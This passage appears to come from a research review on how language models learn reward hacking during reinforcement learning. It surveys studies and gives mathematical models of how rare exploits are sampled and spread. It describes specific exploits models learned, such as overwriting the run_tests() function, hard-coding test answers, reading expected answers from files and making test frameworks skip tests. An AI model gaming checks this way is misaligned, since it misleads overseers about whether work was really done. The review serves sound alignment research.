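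The models trained this way hacked less on short written tasks, such as composing a thank-you note for a grader that counts grateful phrases. On programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, they hacked about as often as the original model. Khursheed and colleagues then trained the models in exploitable programming environments, where they also learned to hack. Continuing to reward adherence to the constitution in about a quarter of the training didn't lower the hacking rate on programming tasks.

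How inclined a model is to hack thus depends heavily on the kind of task. A model can become less inclined to flatter a grader without becoming less inclined to special-case a test, so a low hacking rate on chat prompts is poor evidence that the model will rarely hack in a programming environment.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on an open model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a tendency toward reward hacking in early experiments. The developers built examples from those cases and trained the model on them before reinforcement learning. They also removed leaked solutions from the environments and used an agent to search for remaining flaws, so the effect of the examples alone is unclear.

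### Hints in the prompt

Describing an exploit in the prompt can give a model that knowledge when it needs it. In another set of runs, Golechha and colleagues skipped the documents and described the three exploits in the prompt, while telling the model not to use them. All four models learned to hack in most of the settings the researchers tried, including the GPT-OSS models that had failed to learn with documents alone. The 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model learned less consistently.

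They also varied the wording for Olmo-32B, from complete code to subtle allusions. Detailed descriptions in plain English led to hacking most consistently. In the same sweep, they tried four strengths of KL penalty, from 0 to 0.1. Hacking spread faster with weaker penalties, but the penalty can't affect the starting rate because it acts only once training begins.

The model's instructions mattered less than whether it knew about the exploit. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo-7B with six versions of the prompt, ranging from requesting hacks to warning that hacking is a sign of misalignment. The model learned to hack with every version, soonest when the prompt asked it to and latest when the prompt discouraged it. Hu and colleagues at Meta and Duke found the same pattern in four models. Prohibitions delayed hacking and modestly reduced it, but didn't prevent it. A prohibition that describes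 the exploit in detail also teaches the model how to use it, and training can reinforce the hack even if the model disobeys only once in a thousand rollouts.

### Equal skill, unequal inclination

EleutherAI's first experiments separated models' inclination to hack from their skill at it. They used about 750 programming problems, each with a hint disguised as something like a log entry or an error message. Models from the Qwen 3 family, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters, learned to hack slowly in reinforcement learning unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In the run EleutherAI describes, the measured hacking rate rose about five times more slowly than the reward. Even this rate overstated the hacking, because many of the supposed exploits were genuine attempts at a solution that had bugs but passed a weak test.

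EleutherAI then switched to supervised fine-tuning, using 371 examples of 13 exploit types and testing on the other 13. The table shows how often two of the models exploited the new problems afterwards.

| Model | Told to look for exploits | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | about 35% | about 25% |
| Qwen3-32B | about 35% | under 5% |

After fine-tuning on the same data, the two models were about equally good at finding exploits when asked, but without the instruction GPT-OSS-20b used them at least five times as often as the other model. The hints remained in the problem descriptions, so even without the instruction the models had some help.

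Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked. One exception was replacing functionality with a mock version, a type of exploit that appeared only after fine-tuning.

The difference may come partly from when a model starts to consider the exploit. In EleutherAI's later work on early signs of reward hacking, GPT-OSS models fine-tuned on exploits often began reasoning about the exploit within the first four words, while fine-tuned Qwen models generally did so only halfway through their reasoning or later. A model that works on the problem first may finish an honest answer before it considers an exploit. This doesn't fully explain the difference, because it's unclear why the same kind of training would lead the two families to consider the exploit at such different points.

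### Earlier reinforcement learning

Developers often apply reinforcement learning to models that have already been through it, so the model produced by one run becomes the starting policy for the next. Khalifa and colleagues tested their trained models on HumanEval, where the arithmetic exploits don't apply directly. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share of hacks had risen from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Many of these hacks hard-coded the answers to the visible tests, whereas Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had rewritten the test in the arithmetic environment, so some of what the models learned was evidently broader than a single exploit.

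Ordinary reasoning training seems to have a similar effect. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open models, each made up of a model before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Across eight test environments, the later model in every pair exploited flaws more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in programming environments and 43% in the others.

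The Olmo pair showed the smallest increase. Its earlier model had already been trained on answers from two reasoning models and may have acquired some of its tendency to exploit from them, as Khalifa and colleagues' models did from o4-mini.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports a larger gap between two DeepSeek models built on the same pretrained model. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, hacked in 0.4–0.8% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained model, hacked in 12–16%.

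Neither comparison isolates the models' inclination to hack. The DeepSeek models differ in all of their later training, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that some of the earlier models made too little progress on the harder tasks to be able to hack at all. Greater skill probably explains part of the increase. Whether a hack comes from inclination or skill makes little difference to the next training run, because a successful exploit earns the same reward.

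### Why model families differ

The same model family can learn to hack in one environment and barely learn to in another, so the results don't support classing whole families as prone or resistant to hacking. Qwen 3 barely learned to hack in EleutherAI's environment, but *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports hacking rates of 79% for Qwen3-4B and 75% for Qwen3-8B after training in a different programming environment. Llama-3.1-8B resisted hacking in the arithmetic environment even after seeing demonstrations, yet it learned to end the process early in experiments by Hu and colleagues at Meta and Duke.

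GPT-OSS shows the sharpest reversal. EleutherAI found that it generalised hacking readily, while Golechha and colleagues could not get it to learn from documents. Two other studies make Golechha and colleagues' failure more surprising. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS-120b in varied, exploitable programming environments without documents or hints. The model found its first exploits fairly easily and often wrote "let's cheat" before using one. Khursheed and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20b on a subset of the same environments.

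| Study | GPT-OSS model | Source of the exploits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | 20b | Demonstrations, plus hints in the problems | Hacked in about 25% of new cases without being told to |
| Golechha and colleagues | 20b and 120b | Documents only | Neither learned to hack |
| Golechha and colleagues | 20b and 120b | Documents, plus descriptions in the prompt | Both learned to hack |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | 120b | Found during training | Learned to hack |
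| Khursheed and colleagues | 20b | Found during training | Rose from 3% to 38% on one set of held-out tasks |

One possible explanation is whether the researchers started from a raw pretrained model or a finished assistant. Golechha and colleagues trained the Olmo models on the documents before any instruction tuning, but they had to use GPT-OSS models that OpenAI had already trained as assistants. Hu and colleagues at Meta and Duke also started from raw pretrained models. Across the two studies, all six raw pretrained models trained on the documents later learned to hack, and the two finished assistants did not. Perhaps extensive later training settles a model's approach to programming problems so firmly that new documents hardly change it. But both finished assistants were GPT-OSS models, so the evidence can't separate the effect of the starting point from that of the model family. The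 starting point can't be the full explanation either, since Yudelson and Ivanov also started from a finished GPT-OSS model.

Yudelson and Ivanov's environments gave the model more chances to find an exploit. Golechha and colleagues' problems had three known exploits, each requiring a specific piece of code. Yudelson and Ivanov's models found many more, including overwriting test data, reading the expected answers from a file and replacing the program that ran the tests. The total starting rate combines all the exploits that work, so it can be high in an environment with many flaws even if each exploit is rare. Yudelson and Ivanov also used a curriculum to encourage exploration.

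The model could also inspect these environments over several turns, so it could find a flaw by opening a file. This fits the rest of the table, where GPT-OSS learned to hack when it could find out about the exploit from a hint, a description or the environment itself, but not when it had only read about the exploit in earlier training. Golechha and colleagues' measurements before reinforcement learning also fit this pattern. When the prompt described the exploits, GPT-OSS trained on the documents hacked more often than the original model, but the documents generally had no such effect on Olmo. In one of Yudelson and Ivanov's test environments, the trained model rarely looked for the file containing the reward function, but exploited the file when it found it.

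The difficulty of the honest task probably also matters. Both o4-mini and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct cheated after failing to solve a puzzle, so harder problems may raise the starting rate itself. Honest answers to harder problems also earn reward less often, which leaves exploits with less competition. Golechha and colleagues got more consistent hacking, especially from the more capable models, after switching to problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of the time. Difficulty could help explain the Llama reversal, since Hu and colleagues at Meta and Duke used hard competition problems, while most models in the arithmetic environment could improve by solving the puzzles.

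No one has tested these explanations directly. That would require training the same model in both kinds of environment, with and without the documents, and measuring its starting rate each time. Starting rates would still differ between models. Yudelson and Ivanov trained a second model, Kimi K2.5, on their environments and found it less inclined to hack from the start. In one environment based on real software repairs, GPT-OSS learned to make the test framework skip every test, but Kimi never produced a hack that training could reward. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that poorly chosen training settings may be partly responsible.

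## The odds of finding an exploit: rollouts, groups and prompts

An exploit's starting rate and the number of rollouts give the odds that training samples it at all, and roughly when. An exploit that appears about once in a thousand rollouts should first turn up within the first few steps of a typical small experiment. In the experiment described below, hacking became dominant only after 80 to 100 steps, so most of the delay must have come from something other than waiting for the first sample.

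### From a rate to a waiting time

Let p be the probability that a single rollout contains the exploit and earns the reward. As in the derivation of the rule of three, N independent rollouts all miss with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one rewarded exploit is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula for pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. The derivation works for any kind of success, including exploits.

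When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p, so the chance is approximately:

1 − exp(−Np)

The odds of finding an exploit depend only on Np, the expected number of exploits in N rollouts. An exploit with a rate of 1 in 1,000 is as likely to appear in 5,000 rollouts as one with a rate of 1 in 10,000 is in 50,000.

Let W be the average number of rollouts up to and including the first exploit. The first rollout always counts as one. With probability 1 − p it misses, and it then takes W more rollouts on average to find the exploit. So W = 1 + (1 − p)W, which gives W = 1/p.

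Individual waits vary widely around this average. Half end within about 0.69/p rollouts, 63% end within 1/p, and about 5% last longer than 3/p.

### Qwen3-4B and the overwritten tests

In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) describe the first version of the programming environment that produced the 0.09% starting rate for Qwen3-4B. They wanted an exploit that the model almost never used before training but would learn without demonstrations or prompts encouraging it to cheat. They also wanted every correct solution to earn the reward, so that a hack could not be a reasonable response to broken tests.

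They used 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming. They left out problems that the model already solved in all 16 of its attempts, and it solved about 20% of the rest at the start. Each prompt names the method that the solution should define and adds that it "will be evaluated by calling a function called run_tests()". The prompt doesn't show this function or mention that the model can replace it.

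The environment first defines run_tests(), which contains the test cases, and then runs the model's code. In Python, a second function with the same name replaces the first, so if the model's code also defines run_tests(), the environment calls the model's version. The researchers consider this a realistic mistake because anyone could load the tests before the model's code.

A solution earned 3 points for passing run_tests() and 0.5 for correct formatting. The researchers trained the model with GRPO for 200 steps, with its reasoning mode off. Each step used 16 prompts with 16 rollouts per prompt, for a total of 256 rollouts. They ran each setup three times with different random seeds.

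A run counted as having hacked once one of its training steps contained more hacks than correct solutions. Every run without a countermeasure reached this point after about 80 to 100 steps.

They then tested the trained models on new problems, replacing the name run_tests() with similar names such as verify_answer() to check that the models hadn't just memorised writing one particular function. The models hacked in about 79% of their answers. In another 14%, they solved the problem correctly but also wrote their own test function, so they tried to replace the tests in about 93% of answers overall. The original model and a model trained on the same problems without the flaw each hacked in about 0% of their answers.

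The replacement functions took several forms:

- an empty function that returns immediately
- a few test cases with hard-coded answers
- wrong test cases that match the model's wrong solution
- code that prints results without checking them
- a comparison function that never raises an error
- only the simple examples given in the problem statement

Some of these could be mistakes by a model that misunderstood what run_tests() is for and so printed the results. To check for this, the researchers tried a prompt explaining that the function raises an error if any test fails. The model still learned to hack, but it hacked in only about 21% of its answers, which suggests that misunderstanding may have contributed to the higher figure. The model also learned to hack within 200 steps when another prompt warned that writing run_tests() would overwrite the evaluation. The researchers ran each of these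 variations only once.

Wong and colleagues later replicated the result in a larger set of runs. They trained the same model on the same kind of problems for 400 steps with ten different seeds, and it hacked in all ten.

### When the first exploit should have appeared

At an exploit rate of 0.09%, a step of 256 rollouts contains 0.23 exploits on average. The chance of at least one is 21% per step and 90% within ten steps. The first exploit takes 1,111 rollouts on average, a little over four steps. If the rate stayed constant, the chance of reaching step 80 without an exploit would be about 1 in 100 million.

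These odds are too favourable, because the 0.09% includes failed attempts, which earn no reward for passing the tests. *Steering RL Training* doesn't report how many attempts succeeded. The table shows how the odds change if only some succeeded.

| Share of attempts that earn the reward | Rate | Chance in one step | Chance within 10 steps | Chance within 80 steps | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
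| All | 0.09% | 21% | 90% | over 99.99% | 4 steps |
| A third | 0.03% | 7% | 54% | 99.8% | 13 steps |
| A tenth | 0.009% | 2% | 21% | 84% | 43 steps |

If at least about a tenth of the attempts succeeded, the first rewarded exploit came less than halfway through the 80 to 100 steps. The exploit then spread slowly over the remaining steps, because a single rewarded rollout changes the policy very little.

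The timing of the runs supports the same conclusion. The wait for a first exploit has a standard deviation about equal to its mean, so if the wait averaged 43 steps, the earliest and latest of three runs would typically be about 65 steps apart. The reported range is only about 20 steps. Three runs are too few to be strong evidence, but the narrow range is consistent with a short wait followed by slower, more predictable growth.

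In some later runs, Wong and colleagues gave partial credit for the fraction of tests passed instead of rewarding only complete success. Hacking took over slightly later in these runs, though the difference was not statistically significant. The first hack appeared no later than in the runs without partial credit, so the extra time came between the first hack and the point where hacking took over.

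A higher starting rate shortens the wait further. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the same partly contaminated data before training it with reinforcement learning in the arithmetic environment of Khalifa and colleagues. The fine-tuned model hacked in 4.7% of its answers before reinforcement learning began. At that rate, an average group of 16 rollouts has up to a 54% chance of containing a hack, compared with 1.4% at Qwen3-4B's rate. Ward and colleagues report that the fine-tuning made the model's exploration of hacks more consistent, but they give no figures for runs without it.

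### Runs that never hacked

Wong and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on 992 easier problems, about half of which it could solve before training. The model hacked in only 60% of these runs, compared with all of the runs on the standard set.

Bad luck in sampling probably doesn't explain the other four runs. At a rate of 0.09%, a run of 400 steps, or 102,400 rollouts, would include about 92 attempts to overwrite the tests. For 40% of runs to contain no rewarded exploit by chance, the rate of rewarded exploits would have to be about 0.0009%, a hundredth of the rate measured for all attempts.

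Even if the rate were that low, each of the four runs would have had roughly a 60% chance of finding the exploit in another 400 steps, so all four would have missed it only a few percent of the time. Wong and colleagues extended the runs to 800 steps, and the hacking rates barely changed. The four runs probably either sampled rewarded exploits that failed to spread or became less likely to produce them as training went on, but the published results don't show which.

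### When a few prompts account for most of the exploits

The calculations so far have used one average rate for all prompts. Differences between prompts change when exploits appear and how many appear together.

The table compares two sets of 1,000 prompts, both with an average exploit rate of 0.1%. In the even set, every prompt has a rate of 0.1%. In the uneven set, ten prompts have a rate of 10% and the other 990 never produce the exploit. Training is assumed to go through each set in random order, with a group of 16 rollouts per prompt.

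| | Even set | Uneven set |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with at least one exploit | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Average number of exploits in such a group | 1.01 | 1.96 |
| Share of such groups with two or more | 0.7% | 60% |
| Average number of groups up to the first exploit | 63 | 112 |

Both sets produce the same number of exploits on average, but in the uneven set the exploits are concentrated in fewer groups. A group for one of the ten prompts has an 81% chance of containing at least one exploit. Only 1% of groups belong to those prompts, so the chance for a group overall is 0.8%.

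With 16 prompts per step, the first exploit appears around step 4 in the even set and step 7 in the uneven one. Using the average rate for every prompt therefore makes discovery in the uneven set look faster than it is. The error can be much larger if the prompts most likely to produce an exploit come late in training.

Over a full pass through the prompts, however, the model is slightly more likely to find the exploit with the uneven set. The chance of missing it on all 1,000 prompts is about 1 in 20 million, compared with about 1 in 10 million for the even set. This is because 160 attempts at 10% are a little more likely to include a success than 16,000 attempts at 0.1%.

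The clusters also affect GRPO's update, because two exploits in one group change it differently from one exploit in each of two groups.

Unevenness has a larger effect on how many prompts ever produce the exploit. Schaeffer and colleagues studied the same issue by having models repeatedly attempt 128 mathematics problems and by repeatedly trying to get models to comply with 159 harmful requests. On each problem or request, the results followed the formula above, so the chance that every attempt had failed shrank exponentially. But for most models, the average over all of them improved much more slowly, because a small share of problems had extremely low success rates and remained unsolved long after the others.

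They proved that the shape of the distribution of success rates near zero determines how slow this is. If the number of problems with a success rate near p is proportional to p^(b−1), the shortfall in the average success rate after k attempts per problem shrinks in proportion to k^(−b).

Suppose, for example, that exploit rates are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2% (b = 1), so that they again average 0.1%. After 10,000 rollouts on every prompt, about 5% of the prompts have still produced no exploit, and doubling the rollouts halves that share. If every prompt had a rate of exactly 0.1%, the share would be only 0.005%.

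Discovery requires an exploit on only one prompt, so this slow tail doesn't delay it. But the tail means that a developer who finds an exploit on most prompts can't assume a little more sampling will reveal it on the rest.

Since sampling can't measure the lowest rates directly, Schaeffer and colleagues fit a smooth distribution to all the results, including the number of problems with no successes. On artificial data where the exponent b was known, this method estimated it with about a tenth of the error of the usual approach, which fits a line to the average success rate. The method could also be applied to exploit rates, but the estimate for the rarest cases would depend heavily on the chosen distribution.

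### Where the independence assumption fails

Within a single step, rollouts are independent once the prompts are fixed, because the software draws each one separately from the same policy. If the prompts have different exploit rates, the chance that a step contains no exploit is the product of each prompt's chance of producing none.

Between steps, the policy changes, and the rate changes with it. If p₁ is the average rate in the first step, p₂ in the second and so on, the chance of finding no exploit in T steps of 256 rollouts is approximately:

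exp(−256 × (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T))

If the exploit rate falls during training, a run may never find the exploit, however long it continues. Suppose the model gets better at solving the problems honestly and its exploit rate halves every 20 steps. If the rate starts at 0.09%, even a very long run will produce only about 7 exploits on average, but it will almost certainly produce at least one. If the rate starts at 0.009%, the average is about 0.7, and roughly half of all runs will never find the exploit. If the rate instead stayed at 0.009%, a 400-step run would find it more than 99.9% of the time.

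The rate of an exploit can also rise before training has rewarded any successful hack. In one experiment, Wong and colleagues used perfect labels to exclude every successful hack from the updates, but hacking still became dominant in four of ten runs. Training continued to reward correct solutions that also overwrote the tests, which made overwriting more common in general.

The prompts also repeat. With 992 problems and 16 per step, one pass through the training set takes 62 steps, so a 200-step run makes a little over three passes and gives each problem about 50 rollouts. When a problem reappears, the model has already trained on it, so the 16 new rollouts no longer sample exploits at the original rate. For instance, if the model has learned to solve the problem, it may be less likely to cheat.

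The exploit must also have spread between problems, because each problem came up too rarely for repeated rewards on the same few problems to explain the rise in hacks on their own. If the first exploit occurs at step 5, training doesn't return to that problem until at least step 63. Yet hacks outnumbered correct solutions by steps 80 to 100, when the model had seen every problem once and no more than about 60% of them twice.

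Deng and colleagues therefore built a simulator to predict the course of a run. It drops the assumption of a fixed rate and gives each prompt its own probabilities of a correct answer, a hack or anything else, which it uses to draw the rollouts for each step. The results then change the probabilities for every prompt, including those that weren't in the step. In their real training runs, a policy with a higher starting rate sometimes took longer to reach the point where half of its rollouts were hacks. Repeated runs with identical settings also reached that point at substantially different steps.

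## How a rare exploit grows once it has been rewarded

Rewarding an exploit once barely changes the policy. How fast the exploit spreads depends on how heavily the update weights each rewarded rollout and how soon the policy samples the exploit again. Honest answers also earn reward during these steps, and reinforcing them can make the exploit less likely until the policy stops producing it.

### The advantage of a lone success

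When every reward is 0 or 1, the advantages in a GRPO group depend only on q, the share of its rollouts that earned the reward. The average reward is then q, so a rewarded rollout is 1 − q above the average and an unrewarded one is q below it. The variance of the rewards is:

q(1 − q)² + (1 − q)q² = q(1 − q)

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. A rewarded rollout therefore has the advantage:

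(1 − q) / √(q(1 − q)) = √((1 − q)/q)

An unrewarded rollout has the advantage −√(q/(1 − q)).

If only one of G rollouts succeeds, q is 1/G and the advantage of the success is √(G − 1), which is 2.6 in a group of 8 and 3.9 in a group of 16. If every rollout succeeds, the advantage is zero. The size of the reward cancels out, so a grader that gives 3 points for passing the tests produces the same advantages as one that gives 1.

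Some developers leave out the division by the standard deviation, which makes the advantage of a rewarded rollout 1 − q. The table compares the two versions.

| Rewarded rollouts in a group of 16 | Advantage of each, with division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (an exploit alone) | 3.87 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 2.65 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 0.75 |
| 9 (an exploit beside eight correct answers) | 0.88 | 0.44 |
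| 16 | 0 | 0 |

With the division, an exploit that is the only rewarded answer in its group counts more than four times as much as one beside eight correct answers. Without the division, it counts about twice as much. The extra weight on rare successes helps a model learn from the only correct solution to a hard problem, and it helps the model learn from a lone exploit just as much.

Exploits get less of this weight when they cluster on a few prompts. Two exploits have a combined advantage of 7.7 if each is the only one in its group, but 5.3 if they are in the same group.

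An exploit that the grader accepts only some of the time also collects negative advantages. If a is its acceptance rate and the group is large, its average advantage is:

a√((1 − q)/q) − (1 − a)√(q/(1 − q)) = (a − q)/√(q(1 − q))

Training strengthens the exploit on a prompt only if a, the exploit's success rate, is greater than q, the average success rate of all the policy's answers to that prompt. For example, a trick that fools a judge 30% of the time becomes more common on a problem that the model solves in 10% of its attempts, but less common on one that it solves in half of them.

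### The flat stretch and the sudden rise

The simplest model of growth gives the policy two choices, the exploit and everything else, and one adjustable number θ, called a logit. The probability of the exploit is the logistic function of θ:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ))

Let D be the reward gap, meaning how much more the exploit earns on average than the alternative. A plain policy gradient changes θ in proportion to the effect that θ has on the expected reward. The slope of the logistic function is p(1 − p), so, with time measured in units that absorb the learning rate:

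dθ/dt = D × p(1 − p)

The probability itself changes p(1 − p) times as fast as θ, which gives:

dp/dt = D × p²(1 − p)²

While p is small, this is close to D × p². One factor of p arises because training can reinforce the exploit only when the policy samples it. The other arises because a small increase in θ raises a small probability in proportion to its current value.

If p₀ is the starting rate, the solution for small p is:

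p = p₀/(1 − D × p₀ × t)

The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(D × p₀), so the time to takeover is roughly proportional to 1/p₀. An exploit that starts ten times rarer takes about ten times as long to spread. Under ordinary exponential growth, starting ten times rarer would add only a fixed delay.

The table applies the full equation to an exploit that starts at 0.09%, the rate measured for Qwen3-4B's attempts to overwrite the tests. It assumes the exploit reaches half of all rollouts at step 90, which is within the range of those runs.

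| Step | Exploit's share of rollouts | Expected number in 256 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09% | 0.2 |
| 45 | 0.18% | 0.5 |
| 80 | 0.9% | 2 |
| 89 | 11% | 27 |
| 90 | 50% | 128 |

The hacking rate takes half of the run to double once. A developer who watched only this rate would see almost nothing for 80 steps and then a sudden jump, although the same process operates throughout.

GRPO changes how fast the exploit grows and makes the jump less abrupt. While the exploit is rare, nearly every rewarded exploit on a prompt where the model otherwise earns no reward is the only rewarded response in its group. Growth is then still proportional to p², but with groups of 16, dividing by the standard deviation makes it about four times as fast at the same learning rate. Once several exploits share a group, each has a smaller advantage, and growth falls below this p² trend toward a rate proportional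 to p^1.5.

The model describes the shape of the curve better than it predicts when the exploit will take over. For example, it can't explain why Deng and colleagues sometimes saw slower takeovers at higher starting rates. The model leaves out several factors that could explain this. Most implementations of GRPO clip the update, which limits how far one step can raise a token's probability, and many use an optimiser that rescales each update by the size of recent ones. The alternative also improves during training, so D shrinks.

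Sampling noise matters most at the start, when only an occasional step contains an exploit. The research group Geodesic simulated a policy with two equally rewarded choices and one worse one. The exact gradient treats the two good choices identically if they start out equally likely. In simulations with sampled rollouts, whichever good choice came up more in the first few steps tended to become more likely than the other. Larger batches and a lower learning rate reduced the differences between runs.

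Real models can diverge in the same way. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, ran GRPO 60 times on a small Qwen model that rated its own answers from 0 to 9. All runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, yet one ended up writing hyphenated word salad and another praising its own answer as a 10 out of 10. The grader changed along with the policy in these runs, so a fixed grader would probably produce less divergence.

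### When the intended solution wins

An exploit can lose out to honest attempts even if it earns more on average. In one case from Geodesic's toy model, a hack always earns 1, an honest attempt earns 0.8 on average because the language model can solve 80% of the tasks, and a third choice earns nothing. Each choice has its own logit, which changes by the choice's probability times its advantage. The proportional change in a choice's probability is the change in its logit minus the probability-weighted average change across all choices.

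The table shows this calculation for three moments in training. The hack is at 1% in every row so that the rows are comparable, and the changes are per unit of training time.

| Honest attempts | Useless answers | Change in hack rate | Change in honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 69% | +7.7% | +23% |
| 70% | 29% | −6.1% | +9.6% |
| 99% | 0% | +0.4% | about 0 |

At first, both the hack and honest attempts become more common as useless answers decline. Later, honest attempts are so common, and training reinforces them so often, that their growth makes the hack rarer. The hack starts to recover only when nearly all answers are honest attempts. Its recovery is slow because it is rare and the gap between its reward and that of an honest attempt is only 0.2.

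In Geodesic's simulations, policies that rarely hacked at the start learned the honest solution first and turned to the hack later. With exact gradients and unlimited time, the simulated policy always ends at the choice with the highest reward. But a real run stops after a fixed number of steps, and an exploit that has become rare enough may not appear again before then. Conversely, some starting points that were safe under the exact gradient led to hacking in the sampled simulations because the hack happened to come up early.

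This kind of competition could explain why hacks still didn't dominate the four Qwen3-4B runs on easier problems after 800 steps, and why the six models got better at arithmetic puzzles instead of tampering with them. Neither experiment tracked rare exploits closely enough to confirm this.

Prompts also vary widely around the average of 0.8. When the model always solves a problem, every rollout earns the reward, so an exploit has no advantage. A lone exploit among 16 rollouts has an advantage of 3.9 if the model never solves the problem. An exploit can therefore survive on the hard prompts, which is one reason their share of the training set matters so much.

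Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derived a more general condition that allows for shared parameters. They divide responses into correct ones (G), hacks (H) and rejected ones (N), and assume that the grader accepts every correct response. For each group, s is the gradient of its log-probability, which is the direction in parameter space that makes the group more likely. If h is the share of hacks among accepted responses, that share grows when:

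(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + h‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term, leakage, measures whether moving the policy from rejected responses toward correct ones also favours hacks over correct responses. It can be positive or negative. The second term, which Moya and colleagues call hack bias, is never negative. If the directions stay the same, it grows with h, the share of hacks, creating a feedback loop. For a rare exploit, h is close to zero, so leakage mostly determines whether the exploit becomes more or less common relative to correct answers.

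If each of the three groups is a single choice with its own logit, leakage is −1 and hack bias is 2h. The share of hacks then grows only if hacks already make up more than half of the accepted responses. Geodesic proves a similar result: if two choices earn the same reward, and more than any other choice, the one that starts out more common keeps increasing its lead. By this logic, Qwen3-4B's hacks could never have overtaken its correct solutions, which were about 200 times as common at the start.

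Exploits did overtake correct solutions, and shared parameters may explain why. A policy has more direct control over whether it overwrites a test function than over whether its solution is correct. Successful and failed attempts at a hard problem look much alike, so the updates that reinforce successes and discourage failures largely cancel out. In Moya and colleagues' terms, s_G is then close to s_N and leakage is near zero, so the small positive hack bias is enough to favor the exploit. An exploit that works the same way on every problem can also carry over between prompts more easily than a correct solution can.

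Total reward rises in either case. Moya and colleagues show that correctness falls when the shift from correct answers to hacks outweighs the gain from having more answers accepted. They also prove that it's impossible to tell whether this is happening from the prompts, responses and rewards recorded during training. The record would look the same if every accepted answer were correct, so detecting the hacks requires outside information about correctness.

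### Behaviour with no reward of its own

Training can also strengthen a behaviour that does nothing to earn the reward but tends to appear in rewarded answers. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price introduced in 1970 to track how natural selection changes the average of a trait. Let s be a trait's score for an answer, such as 1 if the answer flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. Let w be the factor by which an update multiplies the probability of that answer. The average of w under the old policy is 1, so the average score changes by:

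average of (w × s) − average of s = Cov(w, s)

The covariance is positive if the update makes answers with the trait more likely on average, whatever the reason. For example, if 10% of answers have the trait and an update makes those answers 20% more likely on average, the trait rises to 12%, even if the grader doesn't check for it. If no answer has the trait, the covariance is zero and the trait can't spread.

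Soubki and colleagues first tested the equation on a simulated policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. A hidden quality determined the rewards, and the trait was only correlated with that quality. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic in which the prompt included someone's suggested answer. The reward depended only on correctness. When the suggestion was right in at least half of the training problems, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the evaluation. When it was right in 10% or 25% of them, or when there was no suggestion, this tendency ended near zero. The Price estimate came within 0.033 of the measured final change in every condition.

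However, following the suggestion also helped the model earn the reward. With four options, a suggestion that is right half the time doubles the chance of a correct answer over guessing. A third experiment is closer to real hitchhiking. Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model during 20 steps of training on school mathematics. Features that were active in correct answers at the start generally became stronger, and those active in wrong answers became weaker. Most of this change happened within three to five steps, but accuracy kept improving afterward.

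The close match between prediction and measurement is unsurprising, because the Price equation is an identity for a fixed trait and the calculation uses the policy's probabilities from both before and after the update. The experiments do show that researchers can estimate the covariance from samples. Soubki and colleagues call the equation an accounting tool and don't offer it as a forecast.

An exploit can start to spread through hitchhiking before any hack has earned a reward. Hacking took over in some of Wong and colleagues' runs, even though they excluded every successful hack, because code that overwrote the tests spread along with the correct solutions that contained it.

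If the grader checks only the program, rewarding an exploit can also reinforce the reasoning behind it. If reinforcement learning started from mostly accidental exploits, like those EleutherAI found early in fine-tuning, Geodesic's result implies that these would remain more common than deliberate ones unless the deliberate ones succeeded more often. Geodesic also simulated policies that completed the training task equally well from good or bad motives. The motive that was more common at the start came to dominate. The training curves looked the same either way, and the difference appeared only in new situations.

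### Exploits that work in many environments

Developers train on many environments at once, so an exploit that works in several can be rewarded in each. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, applies this idea to reward-seeking, meaning reasoning about what will earn the reward. It classifies each rollout as either reward-seeking or reliant on a local skill that suits one environment. In a single environment, a rare tendency to seek reward often fails to spread, because the local skill improves and closes the reward gap first.

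When a model trains in many environments, the outcome depends on what transfers between them. If reward-seeking transfers well and local skills hardly transfer, every environment strengthens the same reward-seeking tendency, while each local skill has to develop separately. More environments can then make up for a lower starting probability of reward-seeking. When the starting probability and the number of environments are both plotted on logarithmic scales, the threshold is roughly a straight line, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the number of environments needed by about the same factor.

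By the same reasoning, a general exploit, such as ending a program before any test can fail, would grow faster than one that depends on the details of a single grader. But assuming that local skills don't transfer overstates the exploit's advantage over legitimate solutions, since ordinary programming skill also helps in many environments.

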